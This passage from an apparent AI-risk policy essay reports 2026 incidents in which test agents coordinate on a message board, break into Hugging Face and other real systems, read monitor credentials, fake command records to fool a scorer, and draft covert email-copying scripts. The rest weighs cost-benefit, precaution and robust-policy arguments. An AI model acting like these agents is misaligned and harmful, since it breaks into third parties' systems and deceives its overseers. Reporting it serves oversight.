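| July 5–7 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over a shared software service; they rebuild it and resume testing |
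| July 8 | Agents get back onto the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

Smaller failures occurred more than six weeks before the break-in, and some staff noticed them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs the company missed and others it failed to act on. In early July, staff repaired the flaw in the software service and reported it to the maker, but those leading the response did not realize that the agents were working together.

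The agents broke into Hugging Face about three days after getting back online. OpenAI's next alert came more than eleven days after they got online. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Hugging Face had caught the intruders itself, with the help of AI that sorts through security alerts.

OpenAI also invited outsiders to examine how the agents had behaved. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

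Many of these agents had to exploit a flaw that could not be exploited, so they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built such a check.

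OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions to copy. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions better would do little about agents that try to deceive the scorer. OpenAI found a likely cause in its training, where agents had sometimes earned rewards after breaking through limits to finish a task. This behavior became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, but OpenAI measured the increase only after the attack.

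METR did not check OpenAI's account of when it detected the agents, which was outside the investigation's agreed scope. The dates for what OpenAI's staff saw and decided therefore come only from the company.

### Breaches that came to light later

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own past tests for similar behavior. On July 30, Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six, the earliest in April (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly, so models that should have attacked fictional targets could reach real ones. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three organizations had not noticed the break-ins.

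Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six, so occasional spot checks would probably have missed them all.

An Australian case shows how long a victim can take to find out about a failure. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, at most 54 days after it happened, but didn't email the agency responsible until September 10. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and the prime minister's office didn't learn of the breach for another nine days.

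ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have told the people affected much sooner. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

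These delays are not unusual. Manifold Security, which sells AI security, has collected 59 public cases from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents caused harm their operators had not intended. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause (IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*). The list leaves out undisclosed incidents, so the typical delay may be longer.

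### The optimist's reading

An optimist can see these incidents as the kind that iterative deployment relies on, which teach lessons while doing little harm. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. The agents reached only five datasets of customer content, apparently connected with hacking tests, and most of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators recovered were part of failed attempts (Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*). Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

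The causes also look familiar. Recorded Future, a security company, argues that once OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test, it should have compensated with stricter isolation and automatic shutdowns. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends long-established precautions, such as giving each account only the access it needs. Better instructions may also help. In a test OpenAI designed after the attack, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

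Companies also changed their practices. OpenAI paused some of its work and extended its automated monitoring of models' reasoning to more training and testing, with staff on call around the clock. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In September it published reports on six more incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

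However, a day's notice would have helped only if someone had stopped the test, and staff who had two weeks' notice in June let it continue. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for stopping work after an alarm addresses this problem more directly than faster alerts do. The rule still works only if staff follow it when a valuable experiment is at stake.

Poor security is also a better explanation of how the agents got out than of why they tried. METR found that some agents recognized the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. The victims' defenses also don't fully explain why the harm was small. The agents gained administrator-level control over part of Hugging Face's systems but mostly used it to look for clues about a test. Agents with a more destructive aim could have done far more damage with the same access.

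### The pessimist's reading

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, considers these events already a "significant loss of control". In the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’*, he points out that the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, and warns that something similar could happen in financial markets.

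That takeover also shows how little time an alert may leave to respond. On July 19, OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the monitor's alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the monitor, but a more capable system might do so and prevent any alert.

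Pessimists fear that an AI system could behave well until it was able to do something people could not reverse. The incidents of 2026 cannot rule this out. People can only study failures they have survived, so a record of recoverable failures provides little evidence about whether the next one will be recoverable. But the same reasoning would apply however many failures people survived, which makes this part of the pessimists' case very hard to test.

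The agents' visibility is also evidence against the pessimistic reading. They left thousands of messages on a company server, wrote out their plans in their reasoning, and used the shared software service so heavily that it crashed. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the investigation, reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They did try hard to deceive the scorer, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what a command had done. The false records the investigators saw were small tests that anyone could easily spot. Still, agents that learn to falsify records for a scorer have learned a skill that would also work on people.

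California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it knew its protections were inadequate and overlooked earlier warnings (Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*). OpenAI rejects this account, and no court has ruled on it. If the state is right, a more careful company could have avoided the failure, which fits the optimist's view of the causes. But it would also be evidence that companies under commercial pressure ignore warnings.

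### What would settle the question

In 2026, the small failures came first, as optimists expect, but developers did poorly at noticing and acting on them. People can measure whether that improves as models become more capable, and compulsory incident reports would be a good start. The Australian government is considering them for AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome them.

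A count of incidents alone would mislead, because companies find more when they look harder. OpenAI has searched through past runs and notified more than 100 organizations, a number that may reflect the thoroughness of the search as much as the behavior of its models. Reports should therefore include near misses, the number of runs examined, and whether a monitor, a later review or the victim found each problem.

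According to an Australian official's email, OpenAI aims to publish incidents that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. But the company decides when an incident is ready. In the Medicare case, even a strict legal deadline that began at discovery would have shortened only the wait between August 12 and September 10, not the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach.

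The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic logs of such incidents and independent researchers to investigate the worst ones. METR's own experience shows why a legal right of access would help, since OpenAI set the scope of the July investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR stands by its findings but acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. OpenAI has since begun testing wider access for four outside groups, though it can still withhold material to protect security or trade secrets (Inc. Russia).

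With better records, researchers could track detection times across generations of models. They should compare how long staff take to stop an agent with how long the agent needs to do serious harm. In July, OpenAI took more than eleven days to stop agents that needed about three days to do serious harm. If later models need only an hour, cutting detection to a day would be a great improvement but still too slow. Failures that nobody finds have no detection time, so companies should also stage some in secret and see how many their monitors catch.

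Researchers also need to know whether a fix that works on one model works on a stronger one. OpenAI repaired its software service in early July, but agents found another way through about two days later. The research model had been trained while agents were using the old message board. Blocking one route left the learned behavior in place, and the model's agents soon built a new board by a different method.

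Astra did not repeat GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to cheat in the tests before its release. But OpenAI ran those tests itself, and Astra may have recognized them as tests. By mid-November, OpenAI had a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.2 (Zvi, *AI #195*). An outside group could test both models under July's conditions, with impossible tasks and a shared service, inside a properly isolated network.

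Such tests should look for new faults as well as old ones. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behavior came from training models to resist prompt injections, hostile instructions hidden in the text a model reads. If so, a safety fix caused a new safety problem, and a test designed only to confirm the fix would not have found it.

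## How the costs of being wrong are weighed

Governments have to choose an AI policy before anyone knows how dangerous the technology is, so they may restrict a safe technology or fail to restrict a dangerous one. The second disagreement between risk optimists and pessimists is about how to weigh these two mistakes, and people who agree about the evidence can still weigh them differently.

### The break-even rule

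Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe if the government does nothing, and *L* the loss if it happens. The expected loss from doing nothing is then *p* × *L*. A restriction has a cost, *C*, whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous. It removes a share *r* of the risk, but it may also add a new risk, *q*, for example by pushing AI development toward less careful people. The expected loss with the restriction is

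*C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + *qL*.

The restriction pays when this is less than *pL*, which simplifies to

*p·r·L* > *C* + *q·L*.

Dividing both sides by *r·L* gives the break-even risk, above which the restriction is worth having:

*p* = (*C*/*L* + *q*) / *r*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost the equivalent of 50 years of world output, and that a restriction costs a tenth of a year's output and removes a fifth of the risk. If the restriction adds no new risk, it breaks even when the chance of catastrophe without it is 1%. If it adds half a percentage point of risk, it breaks even at 3.5%. Bates estimates in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, so someone who accepts his figure should support the restriction in the first case and oppose it in the second.

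| Assumptions | Break-even risk if *q* = 0 | Break-even risk if *q* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1% | 3.5% |
| Restriction costs a full year of output | 10% | 12.5% |
| Restriction removes only 5% of the risk | 4% | 14% |
| Catastrophe costs 500 years of output | 0.1% | 2.6% |

Most of the optimists' arguments concern *C* and *q*. Delayed medicines and slower growth raise *C*. The chance that enforcement leads to a lasting tyranny raises *q*, as do pandemics and other dangers that AI might have helped prevent. Pessimists reply that *L* is far larger than 50 years of output because extinction is permanent and would also deprive future generations of their lives. But making the loss ten times as large, as in the last row of the table, lowers the break-even risk only from 3.5% to 2.6%, because the restriction could itself bring about the same loss.

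### What delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the dangers of advanced AI widely known, has since argued against long delays in developing superintelligent AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that such AI might be able to cure most of what kills them.

About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would eventually prevent all of these deaths, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points to save more of the people now alive than would die because of the delay. This threshold is an upper limit. If superintelligence could prevent only a tenth of the deaths, 0.075 points would be enough.

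Slow growth may also be dangerous in itself. Bostrom cites a 2020 paper in which Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity is in a "time of perils", when people can already build technologies that could destroy civilization but cannot yet afford much protection against them. Faster growth could shorten this period, even if it raised the risk at first. The argument assumes that richer societies spend more on safety. Governments' failure to pay for adequate pandemic preparedness is a reason to doubt this.

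### How much risk growth can justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to work out how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. He imagines a society that can run advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% but carries a small chance of killing everyone.

To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of average consumption. For an American it is about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. If the chance of extinction is 1% a year, the expected loss from another year of AI is 6% of consumption. The gain is 10%, so the society should go ahead. At 2% a year the expected loss is 12%, and it should stop at once.

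In the 1% case, people value their lives more as they get richer, so the society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion:

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
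| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. If it is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling, so even infinite wealth would add only a limited amount and could not justify a large risk of extinction.

Jones admits that his figures for the annual risk are "completely made up", but they are useful for showing how much the answer can change. Doubling the annual risk reduces the optimal period of AI use from 40 years to zero, and changing only the assumed attitude to wealth cuts the acceptable risk from a third to 4%. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to include growth from other sources, which Jones's model leaves out, and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high levels of risk, because a society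 that does without AI still gets richer.

Jones notes an important exception to his cautious results. If AI also helps people live longer, even someone with little use for more wealth can find large risks acceptable, because both the gain and the loss are then in years of life.

### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom builds his case on that exception. He compares humanity to a patient with fatal heart disease who is considering a risky operation, and counts only the interests of people who already exist. They have an average of about 40 years left to live. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years.

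If people had to choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, and *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching would raise their life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be about 33%.

But people can also launch later. Safety research may reduce the risk while they wait, although some of them will die in the meantime. Bostrom gives a formula for the best delay, and it implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

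(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *s*).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and *s* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *s* is about 0.105 and people should launch when the risk falls to 19%. They would wait a little over nine years if the risk started at 50%, wait about eight months if it started at 20%, and launch immediately if it started at 10%.

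If safety work halved the risk every year, people should wait until it fell to about 3.4%. If safety work reduced the risk by only 1% a year, they should accept a risk of 69%. The more slowly safety work reduces the risk, the more risk people should accept. This follows from the assumption that everyone alive will otherwise die fairly soon.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best choice is often to pause for months or a few years once the system exists but before its full release, when researchers can test it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also recommends letting test results determine the launch date. A company or government could accept this advice while rejecting his 97% figure, since the advice is mainly about when a pause is most useful.

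The 1,400-year lifespan matters a great deal. Bostrom acknowledges that if medicine were about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% without superintelligence, waiting 50 years for safety research might make sense. The wait would then add no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does today.

Leaving out future generations matters even more. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept risks of a few percent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should take larger risks. Bostrom had planned to analyze which launch date would minimize existential risk, but he left this for future work, according to the forum version of his paper. In a reply to comments, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance.

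In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls accelerating AI abhorrent under present circumstances, although at 58 he might be expected to welcome a faster route to a longer life. His reaction also points to a weakness in comparing the launch of superintelligence to surgery, since a patient consents to an operation on his own body, whereas whoever launches superintelligence chooses for everyone. Bostrom himself observes that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy.

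### The value of waiting

Pessimists argue that waiting also keeps options open. Economists call this option value, the value of postponing an irreversible choice until more is known.

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it would gain the equivalent of one year of world output if it is safe and lose 50 years' worth if it is dangerous. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.49 years (0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50), so release looks worthwhile. Now suppose a year of tests would establish for certain whether the system is safe, but the delay would sacrifice 5% of the gains. Waiting then has an expected value of about 0.94 years (0.99 × 0.95), because nobody would release a system that failed. If researchers learned nothing from the tests, waiting would reduce the expected value to about 0.44 years.

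In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one whose quality improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some industries could not then switch back. The damage grows with the technology's abilities. Daron Acemoglu also signed the 2023 pause letter.

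In the main example, the chance of a disaster is 20%. If one is going to happen, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. By Bayes' rule, the 20% chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first, starting with the industries where it could do least harm, and to speed up as confidence grows.

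Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8 points. A better technology should spread more slowly because it would also do more damage in a disaster, and because a short delay matters less to the total value of the future when output is growing fast. But when the damage in an industry is smaller than what the technology produces there, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

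Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology, but supporters of iterative deployment believe that people learn mostly from use. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people something, which would be a reason to experiment in a few industries. They also assume that people survive a disaster and can go on choosing technologies, so their model suits disinformation or mass unemployment better than extinction.

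The paper also supports narrower policies than a pause. In it, companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, and the remedies are to tax its use or temporarily ban it in the most dangerous industries. These remedies are closer to Andrew Ng's idea of regulating applications than to a cap on training.

The value of keeping options open can also count against a restriction. A temporary pause keeps options open only if governments will lift it when the evidence improves, and Matthew Barnett doubts they will. Releasing a model's weights cannot be undone, so the argument for waiting is stronger there than for a hosted model that the developer can withdraw.

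### How much to spend on safety

Governments can also reduce the risk without slowing AI, by paying for safety measures. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with the US response to Covid-19, in which the country gave up about 4% of GDP when the disease threatened to kill about 0.3% of the population. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual GDP per person of $85,000.

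In his main case, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. He also assumes that half of that risk is avoidable, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. He finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation puts no value on future generations. Counting one future generation, the same size as the present population, raises the recommended spending to 29.5% of GDP.

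For the United States, 15.8% of GDP is about $4.6 trillion a year, and it is hard to see how safety work could use anything close to that. The result depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones has no data on this, so he ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations but zero in a third, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. With his other main assumptions unchanged, his approximation implies that spending becomes worthwhile once the risk over the decade exceeds about 0.33%. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones has since said he can't give the exact right number.

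### Whether the probabilities can guide policy

All of these calculations need a probability of catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody can supply one good enough for policy (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, 2024). They consider three ways to justify an estimate. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but AI has never caused human extinction and nothing else is similar enough. The second is to reason from a reliable theory. Astronomers combine physics with records of thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The third is personal judgment, which differs enormously between forecasters.

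In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence of how well they estimate the chances of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that this person does worse than someone who reports the true probabilities.

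The disagreement between forecasters could change policy. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' 3% is about 0.4% per decade, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05%. The experts' figure is just above the level that justifies spending on safety in Jones's main case, while the superforecasters' is well below it.

The usual reply is that every choice implies some probability, even if nobody states it. A government that accepts the other numbers in the first example above but rejects the restriction is acting as if the risk were below 1%. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a related objection to their claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. If forecasts are so unreliable, it is unclear how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident of that. In terms of the break-even rule, they are claiming that *q* is larger than *p* × *r*, and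 *q* and *r* are no easier to estimate than *p*.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their risk estimates, while people who oppose restrictions do not. This is a moral claim about who should have to persuade whom, so it is not evidence that the risk is low.

They are right that a government should not defend a law by citing a 10% chance of doom as if someone had measured it. But officials applying the break-even rule only need to know whether the probability is above or below the break-even point, and rough estimates are sometimes enough for that. A measure that breaks even at 20% would fail on nearly all the tournament's estimates, while one that breaks even at 0.1% would pass on both medians. Unreliable probabilities do the most harm when the break-even point lies between those two figures, as it does for many frontier AI proposals.

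### Precaution without probabilities

Some philosophers and lawyers have looked for rules that do not require probabilities. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* describes the signatories of the 2023 pause letter as following the precautionary principle, which calls for slowing down and learning more when an activity could cause irreparable harm.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, including inaction. For example, people can die whether a new medicine is allowed or banned. Applied to AI, the principle would prohibit both releasing a dangerous model and a pause that might let a hostile state take the lead. Sunstein favored a narrower rule for catastrophes, under which people who cannot say how likely one is should try to avoid the worst case, while also considering what their precautions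 cost and what new dangers they create.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out when it makes sense to focus on the worst case. He started from maximin, a rule that tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Followed everywhere, it would stop anyone from crossing a road. Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, limited it to cases that meet three conditions:

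1. People have no reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes.
2. They care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes they could not accept.

He added that the outcomes must be realistic, so that an imaginary disaster cannot block everything.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the probabilities are ungrounded meets Gardiner's first condition, so someone who accepts it could favor more precaution. The other two conditions are harder to meet. Jones's results suggest that people who are already rich might care little about further growth, but a cancer patient hoping for an AI-designed drug would not. The third condition doesn't favor caution if caution's worst case is also unacceptable. Nora Belrose regards a permanent global tyranny as an existential catastrophe. If enforcing a worldwide pause could realistically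 lead to one, maximin gives no clear reason to prefer the pause. It gives much more support to modest measures, such as testing, whose worst outcomes are mild.

### Enormous stakes and public reasons

Critics also suspect that arguments about extinction rely on the size of the stakes. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to bring back a fantastic reward the next day. The man thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But however small he thinks the chance is that the stranger is telling the truth, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly complain that if extinction would prevent the lives of countless future people, any chance of it, however small, could make AI risk everyone's top priority.

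This problem is serious for someone who defends extreme measures against a one-in-a-billion risk. It is less serious for estimates of 1% or 10%, since people routinely insure against less likely events. The case for precaution also doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They reject the argument from future generations as a basis for government policy because it would also justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people alive now.

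Even an infinite loss would not automatically favor restriction. As *L* grows, the cost *C* becomes negligible, and restriction is favored only if the risk it removes, *p* × *r*, is larger than the risk it adds, *q*. If a pause might itself end humanity's prospects, through tyranny or a more reckless race, the size of the potential loss is a reason against pausing as well as for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state needs reasons its citizens can accept before it restricts AI. Their objection also applies to restrictions based on these estimates. A company told not to release an open model is entitled to an explanation, and "some forecasters think the risk is 3%" is a poor one when others put it near zero. Governments therefore have good reason to publish their evidence and to demand more evidence for a ban than for a safety report requirement.

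But people who live with the risk are also owed reasons. If a developer trains a system that it believes has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, everyone else bears that risk without having agreed to it, and many could reasonably reject the developer's judgment that the benefits are worth it. Liberal states have never let people endanger others freely until someone proves the exact odds. When they license nuclear plants, for example, they rely partly on calculated probabilities of accidents that have never happened. Engineers can explain and check those calculations far better than anyone can explain an estimate of AI risk, so the comparison is a clearer argument for requiring developers to produce evidence than for a ban.

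## Policies that hold up under both optimism and pessimism

A policy is robust if it does acceptably well whether catastrophic risk turns out to be low or high, even if other policies might do better in either case. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor want officials to prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. The Federation of American Scientists similarly recommends that officials ask of any proposal, "What would we do if we are wrong?", and check whether evidence of a mistake would arrive before its effects became hard to reverse.

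Planners who want robustness test each policy against many possible futures and look for those in which it fails. People with opposite forecasts can then support the same policy for different reasons. Policymakers usually agree on a forecast first and then choose a policy to fit it. Mengesha (2026) warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that this leads to gridlock when people can't agree on a forecast, and to overconfidence when they settle on a wrong one.

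A compromise may not be robust. Suppose optimists want no licensing and pessimists want a long review of every frontier model, so legislators create an office that must approve or reject each model within a week. Developers would still have to apply and wait, which optimists dislike, and officials would have no time to find the hidden dangers that pessimists wanted the review to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has discussed why a "middle ground" between their view and that of *AI 2027* is hard to find. One difficulty is that averaging two conflicting forecasts produces a third that neither side has reason to believe.

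### What the two camps agreed on

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University hosted a two-day workshop where people with opposing views looked for strong disagreements about the next few years of AI and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who attended, then brought together the *AI 2027* forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen with Kapoor and Narayanan, and wrote a first draft of their shared views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published the result that November in the magazine Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

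Five of its eleven points are mainly forecasts. Both teams expected AI to behave like a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. They agreed that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, its effects would not be normal. They thought models would soon beat experts on most existing benchmarks, but might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet.

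The other six points bear more directly on policy:

- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and have other ways to control it.
- Current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centers or government decision-making.
- Frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should examine models during and after training, and whistleblowers and outside researchers should have stronger protection.
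- Governments need enough technical expertise to follow the industry and evaluate its models.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- Rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous, so governments should watch for it, and companies should quickly publish what they learn about capabilities and safety incidents.

The two teams still disagreed about where AI is heading. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, because they thought AI must learn from slow contact with the real world. They also thought controls other than alignment would help manage AI's effects. The *AI 2027* team accepted this for weaker systems but expected such controls to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman.

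The paper takes no position on licensing, pauses or open-weight models, which are the most disputed policies, and it reflects agreement among only a handful of people. But they disagree about the long-term future about as much as anyone in the debate, so their shared list is a good place to look for robust policies.

Both teams expected that before strong AGI, AI would work mostly as a tool and be unable to operate autonomously for long periods. Events in 2026 have cast doubt on some of these shared forecasts. That summer, OpenAI's agents spent about three days attacking Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target.

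Both teams also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Evidence could refute this forecast years earlier but could not confirm it before then. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers have since devised training methods that reduced ten alignment failures, though people chose the failures and supplied the tests. In the first trials by Narayanan and Kapoor's new organization, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. How much these results weaken the forecast depends on how much human help a discovery can involve and still count as independent.

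Most of the agreed policies don't depend on either forecast. Audits and government expertise become more valuable if AI acts autonomously sooner than expected. The recommendation to spread AI through the economy is less robust because it depends on people being able to keep using AI as a tool. The rule against handing AI control of critical systems doesn't cover cases where AI takes control without being offered it, as OpenAI's agents did with some of the company's infrastructure. Companies therefore also need good security.

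In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy institute, looked for agreement on goals instead of measures. They argue that people will benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their future while living alongside it and rival powers remain stable enough to make this possible. Yuan (2026), who introduced a Chinese version of the report at Fudan University, emphasizes its claim that neither Washington nor Beijing wants to lose the ability to decide its own future.

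Almost anyone can accept that goal, which limits its use in choosing a policy. A pessimist could cite it against building superintelligence, and an optimist could cite it against a global authority with the power to forbid superintelligence. The following month, two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), made a more specific proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient so that the country has less reason to join an all-out race. They draw on how the superpowers stabilized their nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

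### Measuring regret

The minimax regret rule lets economists compare policies without first agreeing on probabilities. A policy's regret is the gap between its result and the best result any available policy would have achieved in the same circumstances, and the rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Climate researchers use this rule because their models disagree. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), for example, ranks emissions policies by their largest regret across 100 versions of such models.

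The table applies this rule to three AI policies, using invented scores in which higher is better. In the first two columns of numbers, licensing works as intended. In the last, it backfires, perhaps because development moves to less careful companies, and scores −45 instead of −20 if the risk is high.

| Policy | Score if risk is low | Score if risk is high | Largest regret if licensing works | Largest regret if licensing backfires |
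|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | 10 | −100 | 80 | 60 |
| Transparency with resilience | 9 | −40 | 20 | 1 |
| Strict licensing | 4 | −20 | 6 | 6 |

If licensing works, it has the best possible score under high risk, −20. The hands-off policy scores 80 points less, and transparency with resilience scores 20 less. Under low risk, licensing scores 6 points less than the hands-off policy. Its largest regret is therefore 6, the smallest of the three, which makes it the best choice by this measure.

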